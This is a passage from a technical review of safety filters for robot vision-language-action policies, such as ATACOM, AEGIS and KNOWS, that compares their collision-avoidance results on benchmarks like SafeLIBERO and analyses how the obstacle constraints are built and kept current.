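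As printed, this inequality rules out no position of the sphere, because its left-hand side is minus a norm and so is never positive. If $y$ lies inside the box, then $b$ equals $y$ and the left-hand side is exactly zero, which counts as safe. The layer can still stop an arm that approaches from outside, because the slack shrinks as the arm gets closer. But if the arm gets inside, for example after a knock or because somebody drew the box late, the formula shows no violation and gives no direction in which to retreat, so the error term cannot move the arm out.

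A signed distance would fix this. Let $d(p)$ be the distance from the sphere's centre to the surface of the box, positive outside the box and negative inside. The constraint becomes

$$r - d(p) \le 0 .$$

If the sphere sinks 1 cm into the box, the left-hand side is +0.01 m. Its gradient points deeper into the box, so the error term pushes the opposite way, towards the nearest face.

The signed version also corrects an error in the printed one that occurs outside the box. The sphere's nearest point to the box usually isn't on the line between their centres. For example, if a sphere of 5 cm radius rests against the long side of a box 40 cm long and 10 cm thick, 15 cm from the middle, the printed formula gives a gap of 2.2 cm, although the two are touching. This error can overstate the gap but never understates it. Tölle and colleagues' software may differ from their formula, since they report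 no collisions with the layer switched on.

A signed distance field can represent shapes that a box fits badly. A box around a bookcase, for instance, would keep the robot from reaching any of the shelves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks* (2022) used neural networks to learn such fields for ATACOM. Liu and colleagues report that a mobile robot using these fields could reach into a shelf and avoid a person while holding a cup upright.

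### Picking up fruit and playing air hockey

For the Franka arm, Tölle and colleagues used π0, a vision-language-action model. They fine-tuned it on about 300 demonstrations, which people recorded by steering the arm remotely and without collisions. The instruction was always to grab an object and put it into a box, in three versions:

- In the easy task the object was a plastic fruit, and the main danger was hitting the table.
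- In the medium task it was a tennis ball about 10 cm from a large cardboard box.
- In the hard task up to three obstacles stood in the workspace.

Without the layer, π0 often hit the table in the easy task and knocked over obstacles in the other two, even when it completed the job. With the layer, every run was safe. The success rate rose in the easy task, where the layer kept the gripper from hitting the table, which left it better aligned with the fruit. It fell in the other two, especially the hard one.

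The layer added little time. Successful runs averaged 23 seconds without it and 25 seconds with it. Most of the difference came from the medium task, where the average rose from 23 to 30 seconds.

Tölle and colleagues report success and safety rates only in a bar chart and do not state the number of trials, so "every run" could mean ten runs or a hundred. The comparison with the unprotected policy is still informative, because that policy, π0, collided even though it had learned only from safe demonstrations.

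Air hockey is a harder test of the controller because the arm has to swing fast just above a table. The policy was OCTO, an open-source model that Tölle and colleagues fine-tuned on 500 shots that a conventional planner made in simulation. The layer enforced 14 constraints: seven kept the joints within their limits, five kept the mallet at the right height and within the edges of the table, and two kept the wrist and elbow up. After each stage of training, they ran 500 simulated episodes. OCTO broke the constraints heavily at every stage without the layer, but with it broke none and scored about as often.

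This is consistent with the 0.1% violation rate that Liu and colleagues found in their own version of the game, because at that rate a batch of 500 episodes would contain no violations about 60% of the time.

Tölle and colleagues then moved the protected policy to a real table. They considered OCTO too dangerous to run there alone, because it might strike the table hard. They report that it played reasonably with the constraints enforced, but they give no success rate. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a real arm continued learning through 3,000 shots over about 24 hours with ATACOM in place. Its success rate rose from 12% to 71%, and the largest violation in the tests stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that the layer enforces the constraints it has, because a robot learning by trial and error sends many bad commands to its motors.

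### Where the constraints came from

Tölle and colleagues assume that the layer has access to the robot's state and a model of its motion, and that every safety condition is a known formula whose value changes smoothly with the state.

Requiring a model of the motion is reasonable for most robot arms. The policy commands joint speeds, so the layer needs little more than the lengths of the links and how the joints connect them, both of which the manufacturer supplies. This model may not be enough in air hockey, where an arm near its top speed may not follow the commanded speeds.

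Requiring a formula for every condition rules out more. Tölle and colleagues call the assumption strong but say it holds in most practical scenarios, particularly where safety is critical. It holds for joint limits and workspace boundaries, and for a rule to keep a cup upright if the layer has access to the cup's tilt. A formula for the cord looped around the pitcher's handle is much harder to write, because the force on the pitcher depends on how much slack the cord has and where it might catch, and can jump from nothing to a hard pull within a centimetre.

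Tölle and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that in open-world tasks "it is not feasible to specify all the safety constraints a priori". Their experiments avoid this problem because people supplied the constraint set, including the workspace limits and the spheres. For the obstacles, they used a pipeline they call semi-automated. A program called SAM2 marked each object's outline in the camera images, and software combined the outlines with depth measurements to place the objects in three dimensions. Tölle and colleagues then drew the boxes themselves to make sure every evaluation run had reliable ones.

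The Franka results therefore show how well ATACOM avoids boxes that a person has already checked, but not how often an automatic system would miss a bottle or draw its box too small. Someone also has to decide which objects get a box, because an arm that must keep away from the tennis ball can never pick it up.

Tölle and colleagues propose two remedies, neither of which they tested. An object detector could find the obstacles and produce the boxes, or a language model could write a reasonable set of constraints for a task before the robot starts, so it would not slow the robot down.

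### Training safety into the policy

Another approach is to change the policy itself, so that it proposes fewer dangerous commands. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a vision-language-action model in simulated homes to maximise its reward for finishing tasks while keeping its safety costs within a budget:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_{i,t}\Big] \le b_i \ \text{ for each cost } i .$$

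Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $c_{i,t}$ is the cost of type $i$ and $b_i$ is its budget. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below one, gives later steps less weight. Each cost has a multiplier that grows while the policy is over that cost's budget and shrinks while it is under.

$\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many episodes, so the budget does not limit any single one. Ignoring the discount, a budget of one violation per episode would permit 99 clean episodes and one with 100 violations. Hu and colleagues similarly criticize this kind of training for treating safety as a soft objective and enforcing no boundary while the robot works.

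SafeVLA also needs a list of unsafe events, which Zhang and colleagues defined by hand. It includes getting stuck in corners, knocking over fragile items near the target, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each violation counts as 1, and they set the limit at 20% of the total reached by FLaRe, an ordinary reward-trained model. That limit is about 2.3 per episode for finding an object.

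Across three tasks, the training cut total cost, its own measure of safety violations, by 83.58% compared with FLaRe, and slightly raised the success rate. But when the robot had to find an object and then pick it up, it still averaged about eight recorded violations per episode (a cost of 8.1). Zhang and colleagues also ran the policy on a real robot, which avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they report no figures.

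One of their experiments shows how much the result depends on which hazards the designer thought to include. When they trained with the same method in plain single-room scenes, without the built-in hazards, the measured cost of finding an object rose from 1.85 to 5.01.

Later work has made the costs easier to supply. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses a vision-language model to score each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is. People still write the questions and set their weights, but they don't have to label every frame. A second network learns from the scores to predict whether the robot can still get out of its current situation safely. During training, the policy pursues its task when the network predicts that it can, and otherwise learns to recover.

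Tayal and Nambi report 57% less safety cost than SafeVLA on average across five simulated benchmarks. The reductions in their results table range from 21% to 74% and have a simple average of about 47%, so the 57% must come from a different kind of average. Some safety cost remains. In a task where a Franka arm had to reach past a single cylinder, the policy succeeded without a violation in 45% of episodes, against 34% for SafeVLA. Tayal and Nambi use no runtime filter and have not yet tested the policy on a physical robot. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead trains its policy inside a video model that predicts the collision risk of each action.

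Training and runtime enforcement can work together. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, describes systems in which a large model turns instructions into safety rules and a conventional controller enforces them. According to the survey, the safety guarantee comes from the controller.

The two approaches also handle new objects differently. If a family buys a fish tank, ATACOM doesn't account for it until somebody draws a box around it, and protects it from then on. A policy trained with safety costs might already keep clear, because the tank resembles glass objects that it learned not to hit, but the family would have to test the robot near the tank to find out. To add the tank to the safety costs, the manufacturer would have to retrain the policy. Training took Zhang and colleagues 15 to 25 million simulated steps.

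## Adding obstacles with an object detection pipeline

Tölle and colleagues drew the boxes around their obstacles by hand, which would not work in a kitchen where objects move every day. AEGIS, Hu and colleagues' filter for vision-language-action models, builds the constraint automatically. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text, selects an obstacle. Other programs then locate it and work out its shape.

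### From an instruction to an ellipsoid

Suppose a robot arm has to put a bowl on a plate, and a wine bottle stands in the way. AEGIS proceeds in six steps:

1. The VLM, GLM-4.5V from the company Zhipu AI, receives the instruction and one camera image. The prompt tells it to name exactly one object, the one most likely to obstruct the robot, by colour and type. It should preferably pick the name from a list in the prompt.
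2. GroundingDINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a phrase describes, looks for the named object. It proposes several boxes with confidence scores, and AEGIS keeps only the top-scoring one.
3. Two depth cameras, one of them viewing the scene from behind, measure how far away each pixel is. AEGIS converts the pixels on the object into points in space and merges the two views.
4. AEGIS deletes points outside the workspace, then the 20% of the remaining points that lie farthest from their common centre. It groups the rest into clusters and keeps the largest.
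5. An optimiser fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the surviving points.
6. A filter based on control barrier functions keeps this ellipsoid apart from another one around the gripper, which is 24 cm across at its widest.

The distance between two ellipsoids has no simple formula, so the filter uses a flat plane that touches the gripper's ellipsoid at one point. The barrier function $h$ is the signed distance from the bottle's ellipsoid to that plane. While $h$ is positive, the plane separates the two ellipsoids. The filter also chooses how the plane rolls around the gripper's surface, so the gripper can pass around the bottle instead of stopping in front of it. All this takes about 0.36 milliseconds per cycle, less than 2% of the total computing time.

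Step 4 deletes points because a rectangular box around a bottle also contains some of the table and the wall behind it, and an ellipsoid around all those points could fill half the workspace. But AEGIS deletes the 20% of points farthest from the centre whether or not they are errors. On a mug with a radius of 4 cm and a handle that reaches 7 cm from its axis, the outer edge of the handle is farthest from the centre, so AEGIS deletes it first. If it deletes the whole handle, the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining points reaches about 4.9 cm from the axis and leaves the last 2 cm of the handle unprotected.

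This matters for the safety theorem, in which Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle if the hazard assessment is accurate, the points are filtered precisely, and ellipsoids strictly enclose both the gripper and the obstacle. The geometry is sound, since two objects cannot touch if the ellipsoids around them do not. But the assumptions hold only if steps 1 to 5 have worked. The optimiser ensures only that the ellipsoid encloses the points that remain after step 4 has discarded some.

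### Obstacles that end up without a constraint

If a glass stands beside the wine bottle, the VLM can name only one of them. The quadratic program then contains a single inequality, for the bottle, so the glass is not modelled. The filter may push the gripper into the glass, because the smallest change that avoids the bottle could be a swerve towards it.

If the VLM names a milk carton at the far end of the table instead of the bottle, the bottle has no protection and the robot may make a pointless detour. If it names the bowl, the filter stops the gripper from picking the bowl up. Even if the VLM names the right object, the detector can select the wrong one of two similar bottles. Hu and colleagues mention no minimum confidence score, so a weak match could become an obstacle if it scores higher than the others.

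Clear glass can cause errors later in the pipeline, when the depth camera measures the object's position. The VLM may recognise a drinking glass and the detector may draw a good box around it, but many depth cameras measure through clear glass to the surface behind. The points in the box would then belong mostly to the table or the wall, and the ellipsoid would enclose part of that surface instead of the glass. Hu and colleagues report no tests with clear objects, so this is a prediction from how depth cameras work. The error would be hard to notice in operation, because the filter would still receive a valid ellipsoid and $h$ would stay positive.

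A cup hidden behind a cereal box never reaches step 2, because the VLM receives only one view and the rear camera only helps to complete the shape of an object that the VLM has already named. Better sensors cannot fully solve this. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), which studies a filter that covers the whole arm, notes that even noiseless simulated cameras cannot protect a robot from obstacles they never observe.

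Finally, a perfect ellipsoid around the bottle constrains only the gripper, so the forearm can still knock the bottle over.

### What AEGIS achieved in simulation

To test the filter, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks in which the arm rarely hits anything. They took four tasks from each of LIBERO's four suites and made two versions of each by adding an obstacle such as a moka pot, a milk carton or a book. At Level I the obstacle is close to the target object, and at Level II it is further away but blocks the arm's movement. They ran each of the 32 scenarios 50 times with slightly different object positions, for a total of 1,600 episodes.

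A collision counts if the obstacle moves at all, but the episode continues, so a robot can knock over the bottle and still succeed. The gripper could move in any direction but not rotate. The underlying policy was π0.5, a successor to the π0 model that Tölle and colleagues used.

| Suite | Collision avoidance, π0.5 alone | Collision avoidance, with AEGIS | Task success, π0.5 alone | Task success, with AEGIS |
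|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 15.25% | 75.50% | 59.75% | 73.25% |
| Goal | 23.75% | 81.50% | 54.25% | 75.25% |
| Object | 23.00% | 74.75% | 53.75% | 80.25% |
| Long | 12.75% | 79.63% | 35.75% | 43.75% |
| Average | 18.69% | 77.85% | 50.88% | 68.13% |

OpenVLA-OFT, another policy tested without a filter, avoided collisions in 15.13% of episodes and succeeded in 22.81%. AEGIS improved task success as well as safety, partly because an obstacle that topples onto the target object can make the task impossible. It also shortened the average episode from 278 steps to 262.

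This is a large improvement, but the arm still hit the obstacle in about 350 of the 1,600 episodes. SafeLIBERO also suits AEGIS in that each scenario adds one obstacle, the number requested in the prompt. The results are therefore weak evidence of how AEGIS performs in scenes with two.

Collision avoidance varied between tasks much more than the averages show. When the robot had to put a chocolate pudding in a basket in the Object suite, AEGIS avoided a collision in every episode if the obstacle blocked the path, but in only 32% if the obstacle was close to the pudding. With 50 episodes per scenario, that gap is too large to be due to chance. The robot still completed the task in 92% of the episodes with the obstacle close to the pudding, so in at least 60% it hit the obstacle and still delivered the pudding. In the Goal suite, however, AEGIS avoided collisions more often with obstacles near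 the target (92%) than with obstacles in the path (71%).

Hu and colleagues do not report the safe-success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot completes the task without a collision. Given their averages, it could be anywhere from 46%, if collisions happened in as many successful episodes as possible, to 68%, if they happened in none.

They attribute the remaining collisions to a wrongly named obstacle, an inaccurate box, an ellipsoid that was too small after point filtering, and contact by parts of the arm other than the gripper. They do not say how many collisions each cause produced. They also describe episodes in which the robot avoided the obstacle but then failed the task, because the detour took the gripper to heights or positions that were rare in the policy's training data and the policy could not recover.

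### An error budget

Each perception step has to succeed before the filter can protect the robot from an obstacle. Suppose that the VLM names the right obstacle 95% of the time, the detector finds it 95% of the time, and the fitted ellipsoid is adequate 95% of the time. These rates are illustrative. If the errors are independent, the share of obstacles with a correct constraint is

$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.86 .$$

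A robot that meets 20 obstacles a day would have an incorrect constraint, or none, for almost three of them. For 99% of obstacles to have correct constraints, each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time.

The errors may not be independent, in which case the same three rates could leave anywhere from 85% to 95% of obstacles handled without error. The figure is 85% if no obstacle causes more than one kind of error, and 95% if the same obstacles cause all three. The second case has a better average but may be worse for the owner. If clear glasses are hard to name, detect and measure, the robot could handle everything else well and still endanger the glasses every day.

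The budget also accounts for only part of the SafeLIBERO result. If 14% of obstacles lacked a correct constraint, and the arm hit those as often as it did without a filter (81%), collisions would occur in about 12% of episodes. With AEGIS, they occurred in 22%. Its perception may be less reliable than the illustrative rates, or many of the collisions may have causes that the budget leaves out, such as the unguarded forearm.

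Two later experiments make the second explanation more likely. Wilkinson and colleagues reran the AEGIS software with the correct obstacle name in place of the VLM's answer. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simplified imitation of AEGIS with one ellipsoid, which they placed using the simulator's record of the obstacle's position.

| Experiment | Set-up | Collision avoidance | Task success | Safe success |
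|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | AEGIS on π0.5, VLM chooses the obstacle | 77.9% | 68.1% | not reported |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | AEGIS on π0.5, correct name supplied | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Park and colleagues | imitation of AEGIS on π0.5, correct position supplied | 79.2% | 70.4% | 59.4% |

The figures for Park and colleagues are simple averages over the four suites and two levels, and their collision rate ranged from 4% to 36% across those eight groups. The three experiments are not strictly comparable, because Wilkinson and colleagues changed how the simulator counts collisions, adjusted the criteria for success and ran the controllers at 100 Hz instead of 20 Hz. Even so, the collision rate stayed well above zero when the naming step was given the right answer, so the VLM's choice of obstacle is probably not the main problem on SafeLIBERO.

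It could be a bigger problem in a home. The prompt can include a list of likely obstacles, and somebody who knows the benchmark can write a good one. The VLM may name something not on the list, but these experiments don't show how well it chooses obstacles without such a list.

The filter also depends on the policy to find a way around the obstacle. *DetAug* (O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis, 2026) applied AEGIS to a much smaller policy that reads object positions directly from the simulator. The robot avoided collisions in 64.2% of episodes but completed the task without a collision in only 26.6%, and many episodes ran out of time. The paper excluded about 20% of the benchmark as infeasible, because every grasp in the training data would have hit the obstacle and every method tested scored close to zero. In Hu and colleagues' tests, AEGIS completed at least 30% of the episodes in every scenario,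 so π0.5 could do the excluded tasks, though perhaps not without a collision.

### Correcting a whole sequence of actions

AEGIS adjusts one action at a time, so the gripper may head straight for the bottle and turn away only at the last moment. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) instead corrects a sequence of ten actions while the policy is still generating it.

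They can do this because π0.5 uses a method called flow matching. It starts with random numbers for the next ten actions and refines all of them together in ten rounds. After each round, the added program predicts where the actions would take the gripper:

$$p_j = p_0 + \Delta t \sum_{k=1}^{j} a_k .$$

Here $p_0$ is the gripper's current position, $a_k$ is its planned velocity in action $k$, and $\Delta t$ is the duration of one action. At each predicted position, the program computes the clearance $B_j$, which is the gap between the gripper and the obstacle minus a margin of 1 cm. It then requires

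$$B_j \ge (1-\gamma)\,B_{j-1}, \qquad j = 1,\dots,10 .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, each position must keep at least a tenth of the previous position's clearance. If the plan breaks this condition, the program finds the smallest change to the ten actions that satisfies it. The policy starts the next round from the corrected plan and can adapt the rest of the motion to it.

If the plan moves the gripper 2 cm per action towards a bottle whose margin begins 15 cm ahead, the eighth action would enter the margin. The program can spread a sideways shift over all eight actions, while a filter that checks only the next action would leave the first few unchanged.

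English and colleagues report 82.8% collision avoidance and 81.6% task success on SafeLIBERO, against 77.9% and 68.1% for AEGIS. The biggest gain was in the Long suite, where success rose from 43.75% to 76.75%. They suggest that late corrections add up in long tasks and push the robot further from situations the policy has seen. Their method averaged 300 steps per episode, against 262 for AEGIS.

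The comparison favours the new method because the new method takes obstacle positions from the simulator, while AEGIS finds them with cameras. The AEGIS figures also match those of Hu and colleagues exactly for every task, so they appear to have been copied rather than measured again. Park and colleagues' imitation of AEGIS is a fairer reference because it also used the simulator's positions. It avoided about 79% of collisions and succeeded in about 70% of episodes, which suggests that planning ahead helps the robot finish its task more than it helps it avoid collisions. The two studies differ in other ways, so this is only a rough guide.

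Even with the exact positions, the robot still collided in 17% of episodes. English and colleagues do not model the arm beyond the gripper, and they represent each obstacle as a sphere. They also measure the gap along the line between the centres of the gripper and the obstacle, which can overstate the clearance, as can Tölle and colleagues' printed formula. When the task was to put milk in a basket with an obstacle nearby, their method avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. Planning ten actions ahead also does not help the robot avoid a glass that is missing from the list of obstacles.

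### Naming hazards or exempting the target

A designer can treat everything as an obstacle except what the robot has to touch, instead of naming the most dangerous object. The filter then needs the target and the destination as inputs, such as the bowl and the plate. The wine bottle and the glass both get constraints without anyone judging how dangerous they are.

Park and colleagues identify the target using the attention heads of a VLA policy, which weight some parts of the image more than others. One of the many heads in π0.5 reliably puts the most weight on the object the robot is about to approach. Their system, KNOWS, exempts that object and builds a constraint for each of the others. If the two leading candidates are too close to distinguish, it exempts nothing. If no safe action exists, the robot makes an emergency stop.

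Because KNOWS reads the target from the policy, it can repeat the policy's mistakes. If the policy mistakes the bottle for the bowl and reaches for it, the attention head may point to the bottle too, and KNOWS would remove the constraint around the bottle just when the robot needs it. "Everything" also means only the objects that the detector can recognise, and Park and colleagues trained theirs for the benchmark's objects. With stationary obstacles, KNOWS collided in about 27% of episodes on average, against 21% for the single ellipsoid in the correct place, which is a respectable result given that KNOWS has to identify the obstacles itself.

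Wilkinson and colleagues detect obstacles without having to recognise them. They divide the space around the robot into small cells and treat every cell in which the sensors detect something as an obstacle, except around the object to pick up and the place to put it. A toy or a coil of cable therefore counts as an obstacle even if no detector has a name for it. On their physical arm they also use a coarser grid, in which a 3 cm cell counts as full if any of the 1 cm cells inside it does. This makes obstacles appear larger, unlike AEGIS's deletion of distant points, which shrinks them.

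Their filter avoided collisions in 91.2% of SafeLIBERO episodes, against 73.0% for AEGIS under the same rules, but it completed the task less often, in 55.5% of episodes against 68.1%. The rates of success without a collision were almost equal, at 52.1% and 54.4%, but 13.7% of AEGIS episodes succeeded after a collision, compared with 3.4% for the new filter. With the new filter, some tasks went unfinished because the policy reached for an object that the filter would not let it touch.

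Treating everything as an obstacle may account for only a small part of the safety gain, because the new filter also protects the whole arm and whatever the gripper is holding. When Wilkinson and colleagues switched off the protection for held objects, avoidance fell to 76.7%, not far above AEGIS. The benchmark also adds only one obstacle per scene, so it does little to test the approach's main advantage.

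Per 100 episodes, the new filter has about 18 fewer collisions than the other and 13 fewer completed tasks. It is the better choice if preventing a collision is worth more than about 0.7 completed tasks. Preventing one is worth far more than that when a robot is clearing glasses from a table where children are eating. When a robot is sorting plastic blocks into a bin, collisions do almost no harm, and a filter that often stops it from reaching a block would be a nuisance.

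Once the filter stops treating the bowl as an obstacle, it also stops limiting how fast and from which side the gripper may approach the bowl, so the policy can knock it off the table. None of these filters produces rules about anything other than contact, such as keeping a cup of water out of the space above a laptop.

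## Keeping obstacle constraints current when things move

AEGIS fits its ellipsoid once, before the robot moves, because naming and finding an obstacle takes too long to repeat during the task. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, timed both steps on a laptop. A vision-language model took about 1.15 seconds to name the hazard, and a detector took another 0.46 seconds to find it. A controller running at 20 Hz issues 32 commands in those 1.6 seconds.

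If somebody slides the wine bottle 10 cm along the table after the fit, the constraint no longer protects the bottle. The filter may even cause a collision if its detour around the bottle's old position leads through the new one.

Even a small displacement weakens the protection. When Agarwal and Raghunathan moved a simulated hazard 25 mm away from its ellipsoid, the filter kept 82% of its reduction in collisions. At 50 mm, it kept 28%.

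### Tracking every object

KNOWS, the filter from Park and colleagues that treats every object except the policy's target as an obstacle, updates the obstacles' positions at every control step. At the start, a segmentation model outlines each movable object, and KNOWS fits an ellipsoid to the depth points inside each outline. At each later step, the model outlines the objects again, and KNOWS moves each ellipsoid to its object's new centre. It doesn't refit the shape, so a bottle that falls over keeps an upright ellipsoid. When the arm blocks the camera's view of an object, the ellipsoid stays at the object's last known position.

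The target can change too, for instance when the robot has grasped the bowl and turns towards the plate. KNOWS therefore identifies the target afresh at every step, using one attention head in π0.5. For each object $i$ it computes

$$d_i = \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}}{\sum_t a_{i,t}} ,$$

where $m_{i,t}$ is the attention that falls on the object in frame $t$, $a_{i,t}$ is its visible area in the image, and the sums run over the most recent frames. The object with the highest value is the target, provided that its lead is large enough. Dividing by area stops a large tray from winning merely because it fills more of the picture. Park and colleagues chose the head after four episodes from the Spatial suite and used it unchanged in all the others.

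They also added a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which the obstacle moves in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. For comparison, they used their one-ellipsoid imitation of AEGIS, which gets the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updates it. Each figure in the table is the percentage of 200 episodes that had a collision.

| Suite | Level I, never updated | Level I, KNOWS | Level II, never updated | Level II, KNOWS | Moving, no filter | Moving, never updated | Moving, KNOWS |
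|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 26.0 | 32.5 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 29.0 |
| Object | 4.0 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 17.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 14.0 |
| Goal | 9.0 | 10.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 90.0 | 90.5 | 30.5 |
| Long | 32.0 | 45.5 | 14.0 | 39.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 34.0 |

In the Goal suite, the never-updated filter avoided all but 9% of collisions at level I but did not help once the obstacle moved. Averaged over the four suites with moving obstacles, the robot collided in 71% of episodes with this filter, 76% with no filter and 27% with KNOWS. The average safe-success rate was 26% with the never-updated filter and 56% with KNOWS.

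These results show that the constraint needs to be updated when the obstacle moves, but they don't show that it needs 20 updates a second. The obstacle stops after 1.5 seconds, while an episode can last 15 seconds or more, so the never-updated filter spends most of a long episode enforcing the constraint in the wrong place. Updating the constraint once, after the obstacle stopped, might have provided much of the same benefit.

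With stationary obstacles, KNOWS collided more often than the never-updated filter in seven of the eight comparisons. The gap was widest in the Long suite at level II, where KNOWS had a collision rate of 39.5% against the filter's 14.0%, and a safe-success rate of 24.0% against 42.5%. Park and colleagues do not analyse the gap, but tasks in the Long suite have two goals in succession, and KNOWS may be slow to detect the change of target because it adds up attention over several frames.

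One KNOWS cycle takes 49.3 milliseconds on average, including 19 for segmentation, and the control period is 50 milliseconds, so some cycles probably run over. The policy needs another 243 milliseconds for each sequence of eight actions, and Park and colleagues ran it on a second graphics processor. A single processor doing both jobs in turn would need about 0.64 seconds of computing for every 0.4 seconds of motion.

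An ordinary simulator pauses until the programs finish, so delays of this kind do no harm there. *LIBERO-Dynamic* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies, instead keeps the objects moving while a policy computes, for the length of that policy's measured delay.

### Following one hazard and covering more of the arm

Agarwal and Raghunathan track a single hazard but protect more of the robot. They kept AEGIS's method of naming an object and fitting an ellipsoid to it, but replaced the one ellipsoid around the gripper with five: one for the gripper, one for the wrist and three for the forearm. Each of the five adds a constraint to the same quadratic program, which has no constraints for the elbow or upper arm.

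To move the hazard's ellipsoid, they use optical flow, which estimates how far small patches of an image have shifted between frames:

1. At the start, the program selects a grid of pixels around the hazard's centre and keeps those whose depth matches the hazard's.
2. It follows these pixels through the video and takes their median displacement.
3. It draws a line from the camera through the shifted centre. The hazard's new position is where this line meets a horizontal plane at the hazard's original height.
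4. If the jump is implausibly large, or the image patch no longer resembles the hazard, the ellipsoid stays where it was while the program searches nearby.

An update takes about 3 milliseconds and happens every fifth control step, or four times a second. Solving the quadratic program takes at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of cycles. Both run on a laptop's CPU, which leaves the GPU free for the policy.

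Step 3 assumes that the hazard stays at a constant height, but people usually lift a glass to move it. If the camera looks down at 45 degrees and somebody raises the glass by 10 cm, the program could shift the ellipsoid 10 cm away from the camera, even though the glass has only moved up.

The simulated tests covered a stationary hazard and five kinds of motion, all at 50 mm/s: a small circle, a repeated 300 mm back-and-forth motion, and one-way "escapes" of 50, 150 and 300 mm. Averaged over the six conditions, with 624 episodes in each, the filter cut collisions from 65.62% to 27.27% and raised safe-success from 29.35% to 50.43%. Task success hardly changed. Agarwal and Raghunathan also ran AEGIS on the same episodes, using a different model to name the hazard. With AEGIS, the robot collided in 35.74% of episodes and had a safe-success rate of 44.90%. The difference in collisions between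 the filter and AEGIS was statistically significant, but the difference in safe-success was not.

The escapes are easy motions. Without a filter, the collision rate fell from 83% with a stationary hazard to 46% with the longest escape, presumably because the hazard was leaving the arm's path. The new filter did worst on the shuttle, where the hazard kept coming back and collisions occurred in 36.5% of episodes.

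A collision here means the hazard moved more than about a millimetre from where it should have been, whatever the cause. If only contact between the robot and the hazard counts, the collision rates are 53.9% with no filter, 23.6% with AEGIS and 13.2% with the new filter. Some of the other disturbances may come from an object the robot is holding, such as a bowl, because none of the five ellipsoids covers it.

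Agarwal and Raghunathan also tried the filter on a small physical arm, an SO-101, which had to put objects such as a sugar cube into a cup while a person carried a bottle or box across its path. The arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the placement in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it. There were few episodes, and a hazard carried by hand moves slightly differently each time, but the difference in contacts agrees with the simulations.

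### What coverage and tracking contribute

Agarwal and Raghunathan tested the effect of covering more of the arm by running the 1,600 stationary SafeLIBERO episodes with the gripper's ellipsoid alone and then with all five ellipsoids, keeping everything else the same. The collision rate fell from 31.31% to 25.19%. With exact obstacle positions, which no real robot has, it fell from 21.94% to 14.44%.

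The robot also became more likely to avoid the hazard and then fail the task, which happened in 1.5% of episodes with no filter and 21.9% with five ellipsoids. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation. A filter that always picks the safe command closest to the policy's can hold the arm at the obstacle's edge indefinitely, because that command may not lead around the obstacle. The paper's method keeps the hard constraint and adds a preference for commands that follow a route past the obstacle.

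The effect of tracking is clearest in the 300 mm escape, where the ellipsoid ends up furthest from the hazard if nothing moves it.

| How the filter locates the hazard | Collisions | Safe success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45.99% | 42.15% |
| Ellipsoid fixed at the start | 30.29% | 45.51% |
| Repeated detection | 30.13% | 45.83% |
| Optical flow | 22.44% | 56.41% |
| Detected shape, true motion | 20.19% | 60.90% |
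| Exact shape, true motion | 18.43% | 60.10% |

Even a fixed ellipsoid helps here, though it did not in most of Park and colleagues' moving-hazard tests. The hazard takes six seconds to move 300 mm, so the ellipsoid's position stays roughly right for about the first second.

Running the detector again during the task was no better than never updating the hazard's position. The program accepted a new position only if it was within 50 mm of the last accepted one, so it rejected correct detections once the hazard had moved farther than that. In 440 of 624 episodes, it accepted no new detections. When the hazard was stationary, repeated detection raised the collision rate by 8.8 percentage points because the fitted shape changed slightly each time. A designer who wants to use new detections also needs a reliable way to tell whether two of them show the same object.

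The collision rate stayed between 23% and 25% for update intervals from 0.05 seconds to one second, then rose to 28% at two seconds and 30% at four. These results are for a hazard moving at 50 mm/s. A hazard moving at 500 mm/s would travel as far in two control steps (0.1 seconds) as this one does in a second.

### From fewer collisions to a guarantee

Agarwal and Raghunathan claim a guarantee only when the hazard stays still, the geometry is exact, the robot starts in a safe state and the quadratic program always has a solution. For moving hazards, they present the drop in collisions as an empirical result. At each step, their filter enforces the constraint for the hazard's latest estimated position, which may be wrong or a quarter of a second old.

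A designer can cover the time between updates by enlarging the obstacle. Safari and Hoagg (2024), in *Time-Varying Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety in Unmapped and Dynamic Environments*, assume that no obstacle moves faster than a known speed $\bar v$ and that the sensors deliver a new safe region every $T$ seconds. Their filter blends the $N+1$ most recent regions, so each one must remain safe for $(N+1)T$ seconds. The robot therefore has to stay at least

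$$r = \bar v\,(N+1)\,T$$

from every detected point. With $N=1$, the choice they recommend for fast-changing surroundings, the update rates of these systems would require the following distances.

| Source of the obstacle's position | Update period | Distance at 50 mm/s | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map used by Wilkinson and colleagues | 0.025 s | 2.5 mm | 5 cm |
| KNOWS | 0.05 s | 5 mm | 10 cm |
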